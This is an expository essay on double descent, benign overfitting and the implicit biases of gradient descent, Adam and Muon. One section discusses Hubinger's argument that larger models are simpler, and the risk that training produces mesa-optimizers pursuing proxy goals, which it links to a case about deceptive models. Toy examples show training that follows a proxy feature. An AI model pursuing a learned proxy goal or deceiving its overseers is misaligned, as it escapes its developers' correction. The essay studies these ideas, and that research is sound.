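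For kernel regression, the outcome depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues, which are the variances of its features, decrease. If the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−α), with α greater than 1, and there is no ridge penalty, the test error approaches ασ², where σ² is the noise variance. The best possible error is σ², so the excess is (α − 1)σ². For the Laplacian kernel on inputs with d dimensions, α is (d + 1)/d and the excess is σ²/d. In ten dimensions, fitting the noise exactly therefore adds a tenth of the noise variance to the test error. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues decrease faster than any power of i, and without a penalty it overfits catastrophically. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes the fit benign for both kernels. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, and simulations agreed with it.

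Mallinar and colleagues found that the Gaussian kernel's error starts to grow only after a certain number of examples, and that this number increases with the dimension of the inputs. A method can therefore be catastrophic in the limit and still work well on a high-dimensional dataset of ordinary size. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Belkin and colleagues that the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels did about equally well on real data.

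Neural networks that fit noisy labels exactly were tempered in experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, who trained wide ResNets to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping a share of the training labels. More training data did not remove the harm. As the training set grew, the relationship between test error and the share of flipped labels approached a straight line, with each additional 10 per cent of labels flipped adding about ten percentage points of error. Networks trained on two classes of house-number digits behaved similarly when they fit every label. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, the error approached zero as the data grew, even with many wrong labels.

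A simpler experiment shows the change during training. A network had to learn from noisy examples that the right answer was always 1. Its test error came close to the best possible value early on, then rose once the network began to fit the noise, and levelled off above that value. The datasets were of moderate size at most, so other tasks or much larger networks could behave differently. But these results are good evidence against the common claim that large networks can fit noisy labels without increasing their test error.

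### Is the peak only a matter of what one counts?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the curves for trees, boosting and linear regression do not contradict the classical account, because they plot error against a parameter count that measures first one thing and then another. In the forest experiments of Belkin and colleagues, for example, the count rises first by adding leaves to a tree and then by adding trees. Larger trees fit the data more closely, but averaging more trees smooths the result.

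Linear regression also has such a switch, though it is less visible. Up to n features, each new feature adds a direction that the fit can use. Beyond n, the fit always uses n directions, and new features only change which ones. By separating these two kinds of growth, Curth and colleagues could move the peak away from p = n. They also defined an effective number of parameters, based on how strongly predictions on new inputs depend on individual training labels. When they plotted test error against that number, the curves had the familiar U shape again.

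This is a convincing criticism of parameter counts as a measure of complexity. But someone who adds features to an unpenalised regression will still see the error peak near p = n, however the horizontal axis is labelled. The analysis also covers only the simpler methods, so it doesn't settle the question for deep networks. And the effective simplicity of a minimum-norm fit with many parameters depends on the preference for small weights and on the features, and doesn't follow from the fit's size.

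Wilson argues that neither double descent nor benign overfitting is unique to deep learning. Simple linear models reproduce both, and a flexible model with a mild preference for simpler solutions can fit pure noise and still find the pattern in data that has one. The calculations above support the claim about linear models. They also show that performance depends heavily on whether the preference suits the task, since the same minimum-norm rule does well with redundant features and poorly when the signal is spread evenly over independent ones.

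*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that double descent is an edge case of questionable practical importance, and that explaining it in isolation is of little use. But it also credits research on double descent with producing better measures of complexity and prompting a re-examination of memorization and the bias-variance trade-off. It remains unclear why large networks often improve steadily with more data, without a peak in test error, even when nobody has carefully tuned their regularization. Nakkiran and colleagues noted this pattern but could not explain it.

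In their polynomial experiment, Lavie and colleagues also varied the strength of the built-in preference for low-degree terms. This preference had no effect when there were fewer terms than examples, because only one solution fit best. When there were many more terms than examples, the preference affected the error, while the number of terms hardly mattered. The threshold is therefore also where inductive bias begins to determine which exact fit the model learns.

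### Double descent in language models

Language models have mostly avoided the peak because of how developers train them. In a single pass through a very large collection of text, each batch is new to the model, apart from duplicates, so the training loss nearly measures performance on new text. The model does not train on the same examples repeatedly until it fits them exactly, so it does not approach the interpolation threshold. Lavie and colleagues recommend the overparameterized side of the threshold for language models, on the grounds that developers can afford only one training run. But this advice does not apply directly to single-pass training, which need not reach an exact fit at any model size.

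Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained language models on mostly unique text, with a small part repeated many times. For some amounts of repetition, the loss on new text rose partway through training and later fell again. When they repeated 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of the training text, a model with 800 million parameters did only as well as a model half its size. They suggested that memorizing the repeated text used up capacity that the model needed for general patterns.

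A toy model from the AI company Anthropic shows how that could happen. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a small network to compress inputs with 10,000 features into two numbers and reconstruct the inputs from them. Each feature was zero 99.9 per cent of the time. With few training examples, the network stored the examples themselves, and their compressed versions formed the corners of a regular polygon. With many examples, it stored five of the features, arranged as a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. The test loss rose at intermediate numbers of examples, where the network had no clear arrangement of either kind.

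This experiment had no wrong labels, because the correct output was always the input. The unavoidable error came from compressing 10,000 features into two numbers. Two outside researchers replicated the main pattern. One, Adam Jermyn, found the same three stages, but at different dataset sizes and with a far higher peak in test loss, for reasons that neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could identify. In his runs, the network began to store general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data, and changing the weight decay did not move this point.

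Jermyn also found that, with 30,000 training examples, one that appeared five times took the place of one of the five general features. This resembles the loss of capacity that Hernandez and colleagues suspected. But a network with two hidden units is very different from a language model, and Henighan and colleagues presented their account of memorization as preliminary and probably too simple.

Repeating training text has become more relevant as computing power grows faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined how best to train a language model when data are limited but computing power is not. With the usual settings, making more passes over the text and adding parameters eventually raised the loss on new text. The best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew.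 Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further than enlarging a single model could. So language models can overfit in the classical way when developers reuse scarce data, and stronger weight decay, a classical remedy, reduces the overfitting.

### What is left of the advice to regularize

The advice to keep models small has not held up well. In the settings where Nakkiran and colleagues tuned the penalty, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones. In one of Hastie and colleagues' examples with missing features, tuned ridge regression did best at a size close to the interpolation threshold, where the unpenalised model does worst.

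The advice to penalise complexity has held up much better, especially for noisy or scarce data, although the right amount varies. Hastie and colleagues found that when the features are many noisy readings of a few hidden quantities, the best ridge penalty for a very large model approaches zero, even if the responses are noisy too. The noise in the features already discourages large weights, as a ridge penalty would. Adding an explicit penalty shrinks the signal without reducing variance much further. A model that does best with no explicit penalty may therefore still depend on regularisation from its data for its accuracy.

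## The first alignment reading of double descent: larger models as simpler models

In December 2019, the month in which "Deep Double Descent" appeared, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote two posts about it. The earlier one explained the experiments and suggested that large networks work well because training prefers simple solutions. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, asked why this mattered for safety. Hubinger answered, under the name evhub (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. The argument has five steps:

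1. Past the interpolation threshold, large and small models all fit the training data perfectly.
2. The larger ones still predict new cases better.
3. The difference must come from the inductive bias. With more exact fits to choose from, training can find one that its bias favours more.
4. The inductive bias of stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in many small steps, is roughly a preference for simplicity.
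5. So, among models that fit the same data perfectly, the larger ones are simpler.

By "simpler", Hubinger meant something closer to low Kolmogorov complexity than to fewer parameters, but doubted that Kolmogorov complexity literally falls with size, because a network's weights contain a lot of noise that takes bits to write down. Hubinger suspected that larger models would have less "essential complexity", if that could somehow be counted separately from the noise. Matthew Barnett asked whether a person's idea of a dog would then have to be simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger replied that the claim compares models trained on the same data, and that a person has learned from far more data than any classifier.

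The claim that inductive bias makes the difference past the threshold is nearly true by definition, because the term covers whatever makes training choose one exact fit over another. The claim that this bias is a preference for simplicity is doubtful. Hubinger reasoned in a footnote that if Occam's razor is the right prior, then of two hypotheses that fit equally well, the one that generalizes better must be simpler. He inferred simplicity from good performance without measuring it.

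### Why simplicity at scale mattered

Six months earlier, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training might produce a program that is itself an optimizer, which they called a mesa-optimizer. Such a program searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This objective only has to produce good results in training, so it could be a proxy goal.

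One of their reasons for expecting mesa-optimizers was compression. Suppose the training environment is a single long maze. A list of every turn takes many bits, but a general method for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a program that can solve all mazes, even though it was trained on only one. They expected the effect to be strongest in tasks such as chess and Go, where positions vary widely but the same guided search works for all of them. A classifier trained on random noise would probably gain nothing from compression.

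"Risks from Learned Optimization" gave several reasons why training might favour compressed programs, including explicit penalties and the design of the network. Another was that a small model has to compress what it learns to perform well, but this reason weakens as models grow. Double descent seemed to provide a reason that applies to large models, because if they predict better by being simpler, the pressure towards compact programs continues at scale. Hubinger had been using double descent to make this argument in talks about the paper, and later made simplicity part of a case about deceptive models.

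A preference for speed complicates the argument. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized that penalising description length makes mesa-optimizers more likely, while penalising computing time makes them less likely because they have to repeat their search each time they run. Hubinger's earlier December post credited the success of modern networks to implicit preferences for both simplicity and speed, which, on the paper's analysis, have opposite effects on the likelihood of mesa-optimizers.

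### Does enough data make the prior irrelevant?

Hubinger was arguing against the belief that inductive biases become negligible as datasets and models grow. The belief rests on a result in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a prior probability before seeing the data, then multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under that hypothesis. If the prior favours rule A over rule B by 1,000 to one, but each example is twice as probable under B, then the odds are about even after ten examples and favour B by about 1,000 to one after twenty.

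But if A and B fit every example equally well, the odds stay at 1,000 to one no matter how many examples are added. Past the interpolation threshold, all the exact fits are tied. Hubinger concluded that every improvement there comes from the implicit prior, which the architecture and the optimizer determine. The conclusion about ties is right, but it doesn't depend on double descent and applies equally to the shape and position rules for stars and moons.

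Hubinger pictured training as choosing, at each stage, the most probable hypothesis from a growing class. At first, new hypotheses fit the data better, which gives a "likelihood descent". Near the threshold, they start to fit the noise. Beyond it, the fit cannot improve, but a larger class may contain an exact fit with a higher prior probability, which gives a "prior descent". In this picture, inductive bias matters least at the threshold, where training has hardly any exact fits to choose from.

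Shah pointed out that adding data while keeping the model the same reduces the influence of the inductive bias, while enlarging the model on the same data increases it, because there are more candidates to choose between on the same evidence. Developers usually increase both. Shah expected powerful AI systems to have far more data than they could fit exactly, and noted that even the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, underfitted its training text.

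Single-pass training has kept most language models on that side of the threshold since then, so conclusions about perfect fits don't directly apply to them. Even when a model underfits its data as a whole, some of the rules it might learn can fit the data equally well, as when two goals earn the same reward throughout training.

### The peak in ordinary training

The commenter samsamoa objected that double descent appears only when researchers train for far longer than necessary. With early stopping, samsamoa wrote, performance always improves with more data and larger models. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak, but thought double descent still showed that larger models are better because they have better inductive biases as well as more room to fit the data. But samsamoa thought it more likely that both factors improve performance gradually across all model sizes,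 with no switch between them at the threshold.

Later work by Nakkiran and colleagues on tuned penalties fits samsamoa's account better, because with the best weight decay the curve had no separate section that could be attributed to the prior alone.

Shah raised a related objection to Hubinger's suggestion that inductive biases only break ties between models that fit equally well. Developers usually penalise large weights throughout training, so the preference for small weights should already help at and below the threshold. Hubinger argued that the threshold is where training can reach the fewest models that fit perfectly, so there are few alternatives for the bias to affect.

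Which of them is right depends on the training method. In linear regression without a penalty, the preference for small weights is only a tiebreaker. Below the threshold there is only one best fit, so the preference has no effect there. With a penalty, it acts at every size. Shah later accepted that the minimum-norm solution could explain the peaks over model size and dataset size, but not the second descent over training time. For that, a network would have to memorize the noise and then, with further training, find a better way to memorize it, which Shah found rather implausible.

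Shah also doubted that the effect was general, because the experiments showed that double descent occurs in some situations, but not that it occurs in most realistic ones. Hubinger had inferred from double descent that larger models are simpler. Shah started from the view that larger models are more complex and inferred that something strange was happening in double descent. Studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show double descent, which supports Shah's caution.

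### Would a full Bayesian see double descent?

Shah noted another difficulty with the picture of two descents. A Bayesian weighs the prior and the likelihood together from the start, so the first descent cannot come from the likelihood alone. The prior may also be strong enough that the Bayesian never selects a hypothesis that memorizes noise. Shah thought double descent could still occur if the hypothesis class contained no good hypothesis until it became large. Hubinger agreed that this was the model he had in mind, and added that current training may give the prior too little weight relative to the likelihood.

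This last suggestion is exactly right in linear regression. In the simplest case that Hastie and colleagues study, the Bayesian can put a normal prior with the correct variance on each weight. The Bayesian's average prediction is then the same as that of ridge regression with the best penalty, and its error has no peak. As the same Bayesian becomes certain that the responses contain no noise, the average prediction approaches that of the minimum-norm solution. This mistaken certainty causes the unlimited error at the threshold.

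Another commenter, FactorialCode, asked whether double descent would survive if one averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probability, instead of training a single model. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, define a Bayesian version of the effect. For each model size M, they take the expected error of the best estimate for a model of that size:

R(M) = average of (θ̂_M − θ)²

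Here θ is the true parameter and θ̂_M is its posterior mean given the data and M. Bayesian double descent occurs when R(M) falls again once M exceeds the number of examples. Polson and Sokolov attribute this second fall to the prior over the parameters within each model.

A full Bayesian analysis, however, does not fix the model size M. It averages over models of every size, so it has a single expected error rather than a curve that could have a peak. They write that double descent "may be partly a mirage".

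The average also tends to favour smaller models. Polson and Sokolov consider the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. If the rule is an arithmetic progression whose start and step are whole numbers from −50 to 50, there are 101² possible rules. Only one gives this sequence, so its probability is about 0.0001. A cubic can also fit all four numbers exactly, but a model that allows a much larger set of cubics spreads its probability over many more sequences and may give this one less. By this standard the larger model is more complex, even if a particular function inside it is simple and predicts well.

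Their numerical demonstration does not answer FactorialCode's question, because it used a single minimum-norm fit at each degree rather than a Bayesian average. They fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to twenty noisy samples of a sine wave. Test error was lowest at about degree 5, peaked near degree 20 and then fell again. For neural networks, a reader of Hubinger's earlier post pointed to work by Wilson's group in which double descent effectively vanished with Bayesian averaging. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that voting among networks helps most near the threshold.

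### A smaller norm is not a shorter description

There is one sense in which larger models provably are simpler. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, considers a class of functions H₁ that lies inside a larger class H₂. Let S₁ and S₂ be the functions in each class that fit the training data exactly. Every function in S₁ is also in S₂, so

min over S₂ of ‖f‖ ≤ min over S₁ of ‖f‖

where ‖f‖ is the norm of the function. Enlarging the class adds candidates without removing any, so the smallest norm among the exact fits can only fall or stay the same. If training returns the smallest-norm fit, the larger model is at least as simple in this sense. For suitable norms a smaller value means a smoother function, and Belkin calls choosing the smoothest exact fit a very pure form of Occam's razor.

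A smaller norm leads to better predictions only if the norm is the right measure for the task, and Belkin states this condition as an assumption. In the simplest case that Hastie and colleagues studied, enlarging an already large model could shrink its fitted weights and still worsen its predictions, because the task grew along with the model.

The inequality holds for any measure, including description length, so the shortest exact fit in the larger class is no longer than the shortest one in the smaller class. But this applies to the trained model only if training minimizes description length. Training that minimizes the norm instead can produce a fit with a longer description.

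Suppose the only training example has three features, with values 1, 0.7 and −0.4, and a response of 1. A model that uses only the first feature must give it a weight of 1. A model that uses all three has minimum-norm weights of about 0.61, 0.42 and −0.24. Its squared norm is about 0.61 instead of 1, but it has three weights to write down instead of one. The larger model could also fit the example by putting a weight of 1 on the first feature and ignoring the others. That rule is shorter to write down, but its norm is larger, so minimum-norm training does not produce it.

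A large network need not have a long description either. Anyone with the training data, the program and the random seed can repeat the training and get the same weights, so the shortest description is at most about as long as those three together, however many weights there are. Hubinger's claim is therefore not absurd, but this limit does not fall as the network grows, so it gives no reason to think that larger networks have shorter descriptions.

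John Maxwell made the general objection in a comment to Hubinger. People in machine learning use "simple" for two different properties, being smooth and being short to describe. A tall square wave, for example, isn't smooth but can be described in a few symbols. Of these two properties, a penalty on squared weights increases only a model's smoothness, and rounding the weights only shortens its description. The case for mesa-optimizers is about description length, so a preference for smooth functions would not support it.

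Maxwell added that even if smooth functions tended to be compressible, it would not follow that training finds optimizers. Smooth functions and optimizers could both be compressible without one being evidence of the other, just as cats and dogs are both mammals but seeing a cat is not evidence of a dog. Maxwell still expected description length to matter in the long term, because a competitive AI system would have to eliminate redundancy in its own thinking.

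A possible reply is that behaviours with short descriptions correspond to more settings of the weights, so training is more likely to arrive at them. Commenters on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) debated this, and one offered a counterexample in which the model is just a square matrix that multiplies its input. Some matrices have simpler behaviour than others, but a random matrix is almost never one of them, and its behaviour generally has no description shorter than the matrix itself. The reply therefore needs further assumptions about how weights relate to behaviour in real networks.

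### Can a network afford to search?

An optimizer has a short description largely because it repeats the same step many times. A commenter under *Inductive biases stick around* pointed out that a basic feed-forward network uses each weight only once per input, so training has to build the step again for every repetition. A program needs only a few extra symbols to repeat a block fifty times, but in such a network fifty copies of the block add fifty times as much to the squared length of the weights as one copy does. A transformer applies the same weights to every word, but in parallel, so within one pass it cannot feed the result of a step back through the same weights.

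The objection is weaker for recurrent networks, which do reuse their weights in sequence. Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that these networks were more likely to produce mesa-optimizers. A transformer also reuses its weights in sequence when it generates text, since each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* makes a similar argument about limits on computation. If computing time is unlimited, the shortest program for a task is often a crude search, such as sorting a list by shuffling it until it is in order. But a network can perform only a fixed number of operations on each input, and learned rules of thumb might use them better than search. The post makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomised mazes. John Wentworth replied that its idea of search was too narrow. He argued that people solving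 hard problems test few complete solutions and work mostly on subproblems and analogies, which are general methods that need much less computation than trying everything.

Shah thought that the case for mesa-optimizers should not depend on larger models being simpler. Humans, after all, are optimizers, and Shah counted them as underparameterized. Hubinger and colleagues also had an argument that does not use description length. They measured optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the environment contains N situations that each need a different policy. A learned program that adds x bits of its own search in each situation costs training f(x) bits to produce. The optimization available in each situation is then

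(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and a program with 5 bits of search takes 100 bits to produce. With ten situations, the search program gets 95 bits in each, while rules that training tunes directly get 100. With 1,000 situations, the search program gets 5.9 bits in each and the rules get 1. More varied environments therefore favour search. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They also noted that gradient descent improves a network step by step, but a search procedure may not improve performance at all until a large part of it is in place.

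## What gradient descent prefers among solutions that fit perfectly

Whether larger models are simpler depends on what training minimizes when many solutions fit the data exactly. For linear regression, we can derive the exact answer in a few lines.

Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and their responses in a vector y. The model's predictions are Xw, and the loss is half the squared length of y − Xw. With step size η, gradient descent repeatedly makes the update

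w ← w + η Xᵀ(y − Xw)

The term Xᵀ(y − Xw) adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's current error on it. If the weights start at zero, they are therefore a combination of training inputs at every step, so w = Xᵀa for some list of coefficients a. When training reaches an exact fit, XXᵀa = y, and so

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This is the minimum-norm solution. Any other exact fit differs from it by a nonzero vector z with Xz = 0. This z is at right angles to every training input, and therefore to w, so adding it makes the weight vector longer. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Ashia Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the argument also covers stochastic gradient descent and momentum, because they too only add up combinations of training inputs. If some inputs are combinations of others, XXᵀ has no inverse, and Zhao gives the same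 result with a pseudo-inverse.

The loss has no term that penalizes the length of w. Gradient descent finds the shortest w that fits perfectly because it starts at zero and moves only in directions that are combinations of the training inputs. From any other starting point, it ends at the exact fit nearest to that point.

### An intended feature and a proxy

Suppose a linear model predicts y from two features. In training, the intended feature always equals y and the proxy feature always equals 3y. If w₁ is the weight on the intended feature and w₂ is the weight on the proxy, the model fits every training example when w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The intended rule (1, 0) satisfies this equation, and so do the proxy rule (0, 1/3) and infinitely many mixtures of the two.

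With a step size of 0.05 and one training example, where y = 1 and so the input is (1, 3), gradient descent moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.15), then to (0.075, 0.225), and they approach (0.1, 0.3). More examples of the same kind do not change this limit. The proxy's weight grows three times as fast because its feature is three times as large. That weight is also multiplied by the larger feature, so the proxy supplies nine tenths of the output.

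On a new input (1, −3), the intended feature indicates a response of 1 and the proxy indicates −1. The model's output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it follows the proxy. A ridge penalty of λ changes the weights to 1/(10 + λ) and 3/(10 + λ). Both weights shrink in the same proportion, so the output stays negative however large the penalty is.

Other measures of size select other weights. The table also shows what happens if the intended feature is 9y instead of y.

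| What the fit minimizes | Weights | Output when the features disagree | Weights with intended feature 9y | Output when the features disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.8 | (0.1, 0.033) | 0.8 |
| Squared error plus ridge penalty, λ = 10 | (0.05, 0.15) | −0.4 | (0.09, 0.03) | 0.72 |
| Largest single weight | (0.25, 0.25) | −0.5 | (0.083, 0.083) | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute weights | (0, 0.333) | −1 | (0.111, 0) | 1 |

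The sum of absolute weights is a common stand-in for sparsity (using few features). The intended rule (1, 0) is just as sparse as the proxy rule, but its sum is 1, while the proxy rule's is 1/3.

Rescaling the intended feature reverses the choice in every row, although it changes only the size of the weight that the intended rule needs. It adds no information and leaves the rule just as easy to describe. "Simple" here means needing small weights in this parametrization, the particular way the weights produce the output. Lavie and colleagues state the general rule that gradient descent favours features with larger norm because they need smaller weights. This is also why the scaling of the basis functions mattered in Nakkiran and colleagues' polynomial fits. This preference can make overfitting benign when the features with larger norm carry the signal, but in the two-feature example it selects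 the proxy.

One more training example can override this preference. If the input (1, −3) appears in training with the correct, noise-free response of 1, the weights must also satisfy w₁ − 3w₂ = 1. Only (1, 0) satisfies both equations.

But the exception may take a long time to have this effect. Suppose it is one of 1,000 examples, each with y = 1 or −1, and the step size is still 0.05 on the average loss. The model fits the other 999 examples to within 1 per cent after ten steps, but needs about 3,300 steps before its output on the exception is even positive. If training stops early, the model still follows the proxy. It also does so with a ridge penalty of 0.1, which gives weights of about (0.13, 0.29). A large network might also memorize the exception and keep using the proxy elsewhere, which a model with two weights cannot do.

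### Changing the parametrization

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) studied a linear model in which each feature's coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, u² − v². The model can express exactly the same rules as ordinary linear regression. All the weights start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero. Gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients when α is very large, and at the one with the smallest sum of the coefficients' absolute values when α is tiny.

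In the two-feature example, the formula gives coefficients of about (0.10, 0.30) for α = 1 and (0.03, 0.32) for α = 0.1. A small change to u changes u² in proportion to u, so a coefficient made from tiny weights grows very slowly at first, then faster as it gets larger. The stronger feature's coefficient speeds up sooner and fits the data before the weaker one has grown much.

This preference helps when the true rule uses few features. If only r of d features matter, roughly r log d examples are enough with a tiny α, whereas a large α requires a number proportional to d. Woodworth and colleagues found a similar change of behaviour in nonlinear networks. They also showed that getting close to the sparse limit can require an exponentially small α, which may make training too slow to test that limit.

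A network's norm can change when its function does not. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the weights into the unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function the same. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this rescaling raises their squared norm from 2 to about 100. Zhao notes that such changes also affect the gradients, so a claim about an optimizer's implicit bias is incomplete unless it specifies the parametrization.

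### Classification and the widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the right answers. If the model can separate the data perfectly, no finite weights minimize this loss, so the weights grow without limit. The predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where a linear classifier ends up. Let the labels yᵢ be 1 or −1. After t steps, the weights are

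w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ(ŵ · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example. For almost all datasets, the remainder stays bounded. The direction of ŵ gives the maximum margin, which means that the boundary between the classes is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In the two-feature example, ŵ is again (0.1, 0.3), so the classifier puts the input (1, −3) in the proxy's class. Unlike in regression, the starting weights make no difference in the limit.

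Gradient descent approaches this limit very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. After 400 passes it misclassified only 0.07 per cent of the training pictures. Over the remaining 3,600, its error on held-back pictures fell from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent, while its loss on them rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Both changes fit the theory, because the boundary can still improve as the weights grow, while the remaining mistakes become more confident. But the gain in accuracy was small, and a single run of a nonlinear network cannot show that a wider margin produced it.

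*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to a class of deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that units add to their inputs) have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin among the training examples by the L-th power of the weight vector's length. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases.

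This result is weaker than the one for linear models. The direction of the weights approaches points that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum (KKT points), but these need not have the widest possible margin. The margin also grew slowly in practice. With a fixed learning rate on MNIST, it reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Increasing the learning rate as the loss fell raised the margin to about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far lower than in any ordinary training run.

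### Low rank, and a preference that no norm describes

Matrix completion shows that not every implicit bias can be described as minimizing some norm. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. The model represents the table as a product of two or more matrices, which makes the model a linear network with several layers. When gradient descent starts close to zero, it tends to produce a table of low rank, in which the rows are combinations of a few patterns.

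Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured that it minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. (The singular values are the amounts by which a matrix stretches inputs along its main directions, and the rank is the number that are not zero.) Arora and colleagues conjectured instead that no norm could describe the preference. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the question with a table of two rows and two columns:

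| | |
|---|---|
| a | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Only the entry a is missing. The two singular values multiply to 1 whatever the value of a, so the rank is always two. At a = 0, both singular values are 1. At a = 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the table is already close to a rank-one table. Approaching rank one requires a to grow without limit, while keeping any norm near its minimum requires a to stay bounded. The nuclear norm, for example, is smallest at a = 0.

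Razin and Cohen proved that, with probability at least one half over the random starting weights, a goes towards infinity as the loss goes to zero. Every norm of the completed table then grows without limit, while its effective rank falls towards one. Their proof assumes infinitely small steps and starting weights that are balanced between the layers, and it doesn't establish that gradient descent minimizes rank in general. But it refutes the idea that some norm of the learned function always explains which solution gradient descent chooses.

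### Adam and Muon have different preferences

Most large models are not trained with plain gradient descent. Adam, a common alternative, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients. In the two-feature example, the proxy's gradient is always three times the intended feature's, so the division cancels the factor of three and both weights grow at the same rate. Wilson and colleagues proved that Adam and two related methods end at equal weights in such cases, which here means (0.25, 0.25). The model still follows the proxy, but the intended feature supplies a quarter of its output, compared with a tenth under plain gradient descent.

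Equal weights can also make a model misclassify new examples. Wilson and colleagues constructed data in which one feature is the correct label, two features always equal 1, and every example has further features that no other example shares. If most training examples are positive, adaptive methods give the label and the two constants equal positive weights. Together, the constants outweigh the label, so the model classifies every new example as positive. Gradient descent makes no mistakes on the same data. In their 2017 experiments, adaptive methods also generalized worse on real tasks. However, AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, has since become the usual choice for transformers.

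Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, makes all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update equal, so strong patterns in the gradient have no advantage over weak ones. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) showed that both optimizers still favour wide margins in such networks. The margin is measured relative to the largest single weight for Adam, and relative to the largest singular value of any weight matrix for Muon.

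Experiments tested this by training small networks to tell odd from even digits. Gradient descent with normalized steps reached the widest margin when the weights were measured by the ordinary length of the weight vector, and Muon did when they were measured by its own norm. When they were measured by the largest single weight, Adam and a simpler method that uses only the signs of the gradients reached the widest margins. The theorem assumes smooth units, a shrinking learning rate and a weight direction that converges, and it again guarantees only KKT points. ReLU networks behaved similarly in the experiments, although the proof does not cover them.

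Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examined how these differences affect the features a network uses. In deep linear networks that start near zero, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate. In a simplified model of attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier words to use, gradient descent likewise trained the attention heads one by one, while the simplified Muon trained them together.

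Their main experiment resembles the two-feature example. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST digit, at a position that depended on the class, so either the digit or the pixel was enough to identify the label. On test images where the two disagreed, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the network trained with Muon did better at recognizing digits without it. Learning the strongest feature first can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether that feature is the intended one or the proxy.

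In another task, a linear network had to learn one rule shared by seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. Stochastic gradient descent and the simplified Muon both fit those 14 perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution of rank four, which also worked on the unseen pairings, while the simplified Muon learned the seen pairings separately and did poorly on the rest. A two-layer transformer trained to count around a cycle in steps of various sizes showed a similar difference on an unseen step size.

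These models were very small. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large models with stochastic gradient descent because of instabilities, so the same comparison is hard to make at scale. The wider evidence on Muon is also mixed. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) is more favourable to Muon, but it compares Muon with a different optimizer, Adam.

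### How far the theorems reach

Recent results bring the theory closer to transformers. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) applies Soudry and colleagues' theorem directly to a simplified transformer whose output is linear in its trained weights. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a similar result for a minimal attention model that has to find a matching item and copy what follows it. As the model's weights grow, its attention concentrates entirely on the correct match. According to *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), training can concentrate attention on a few items even when a more uniform spread would give the same predictions.

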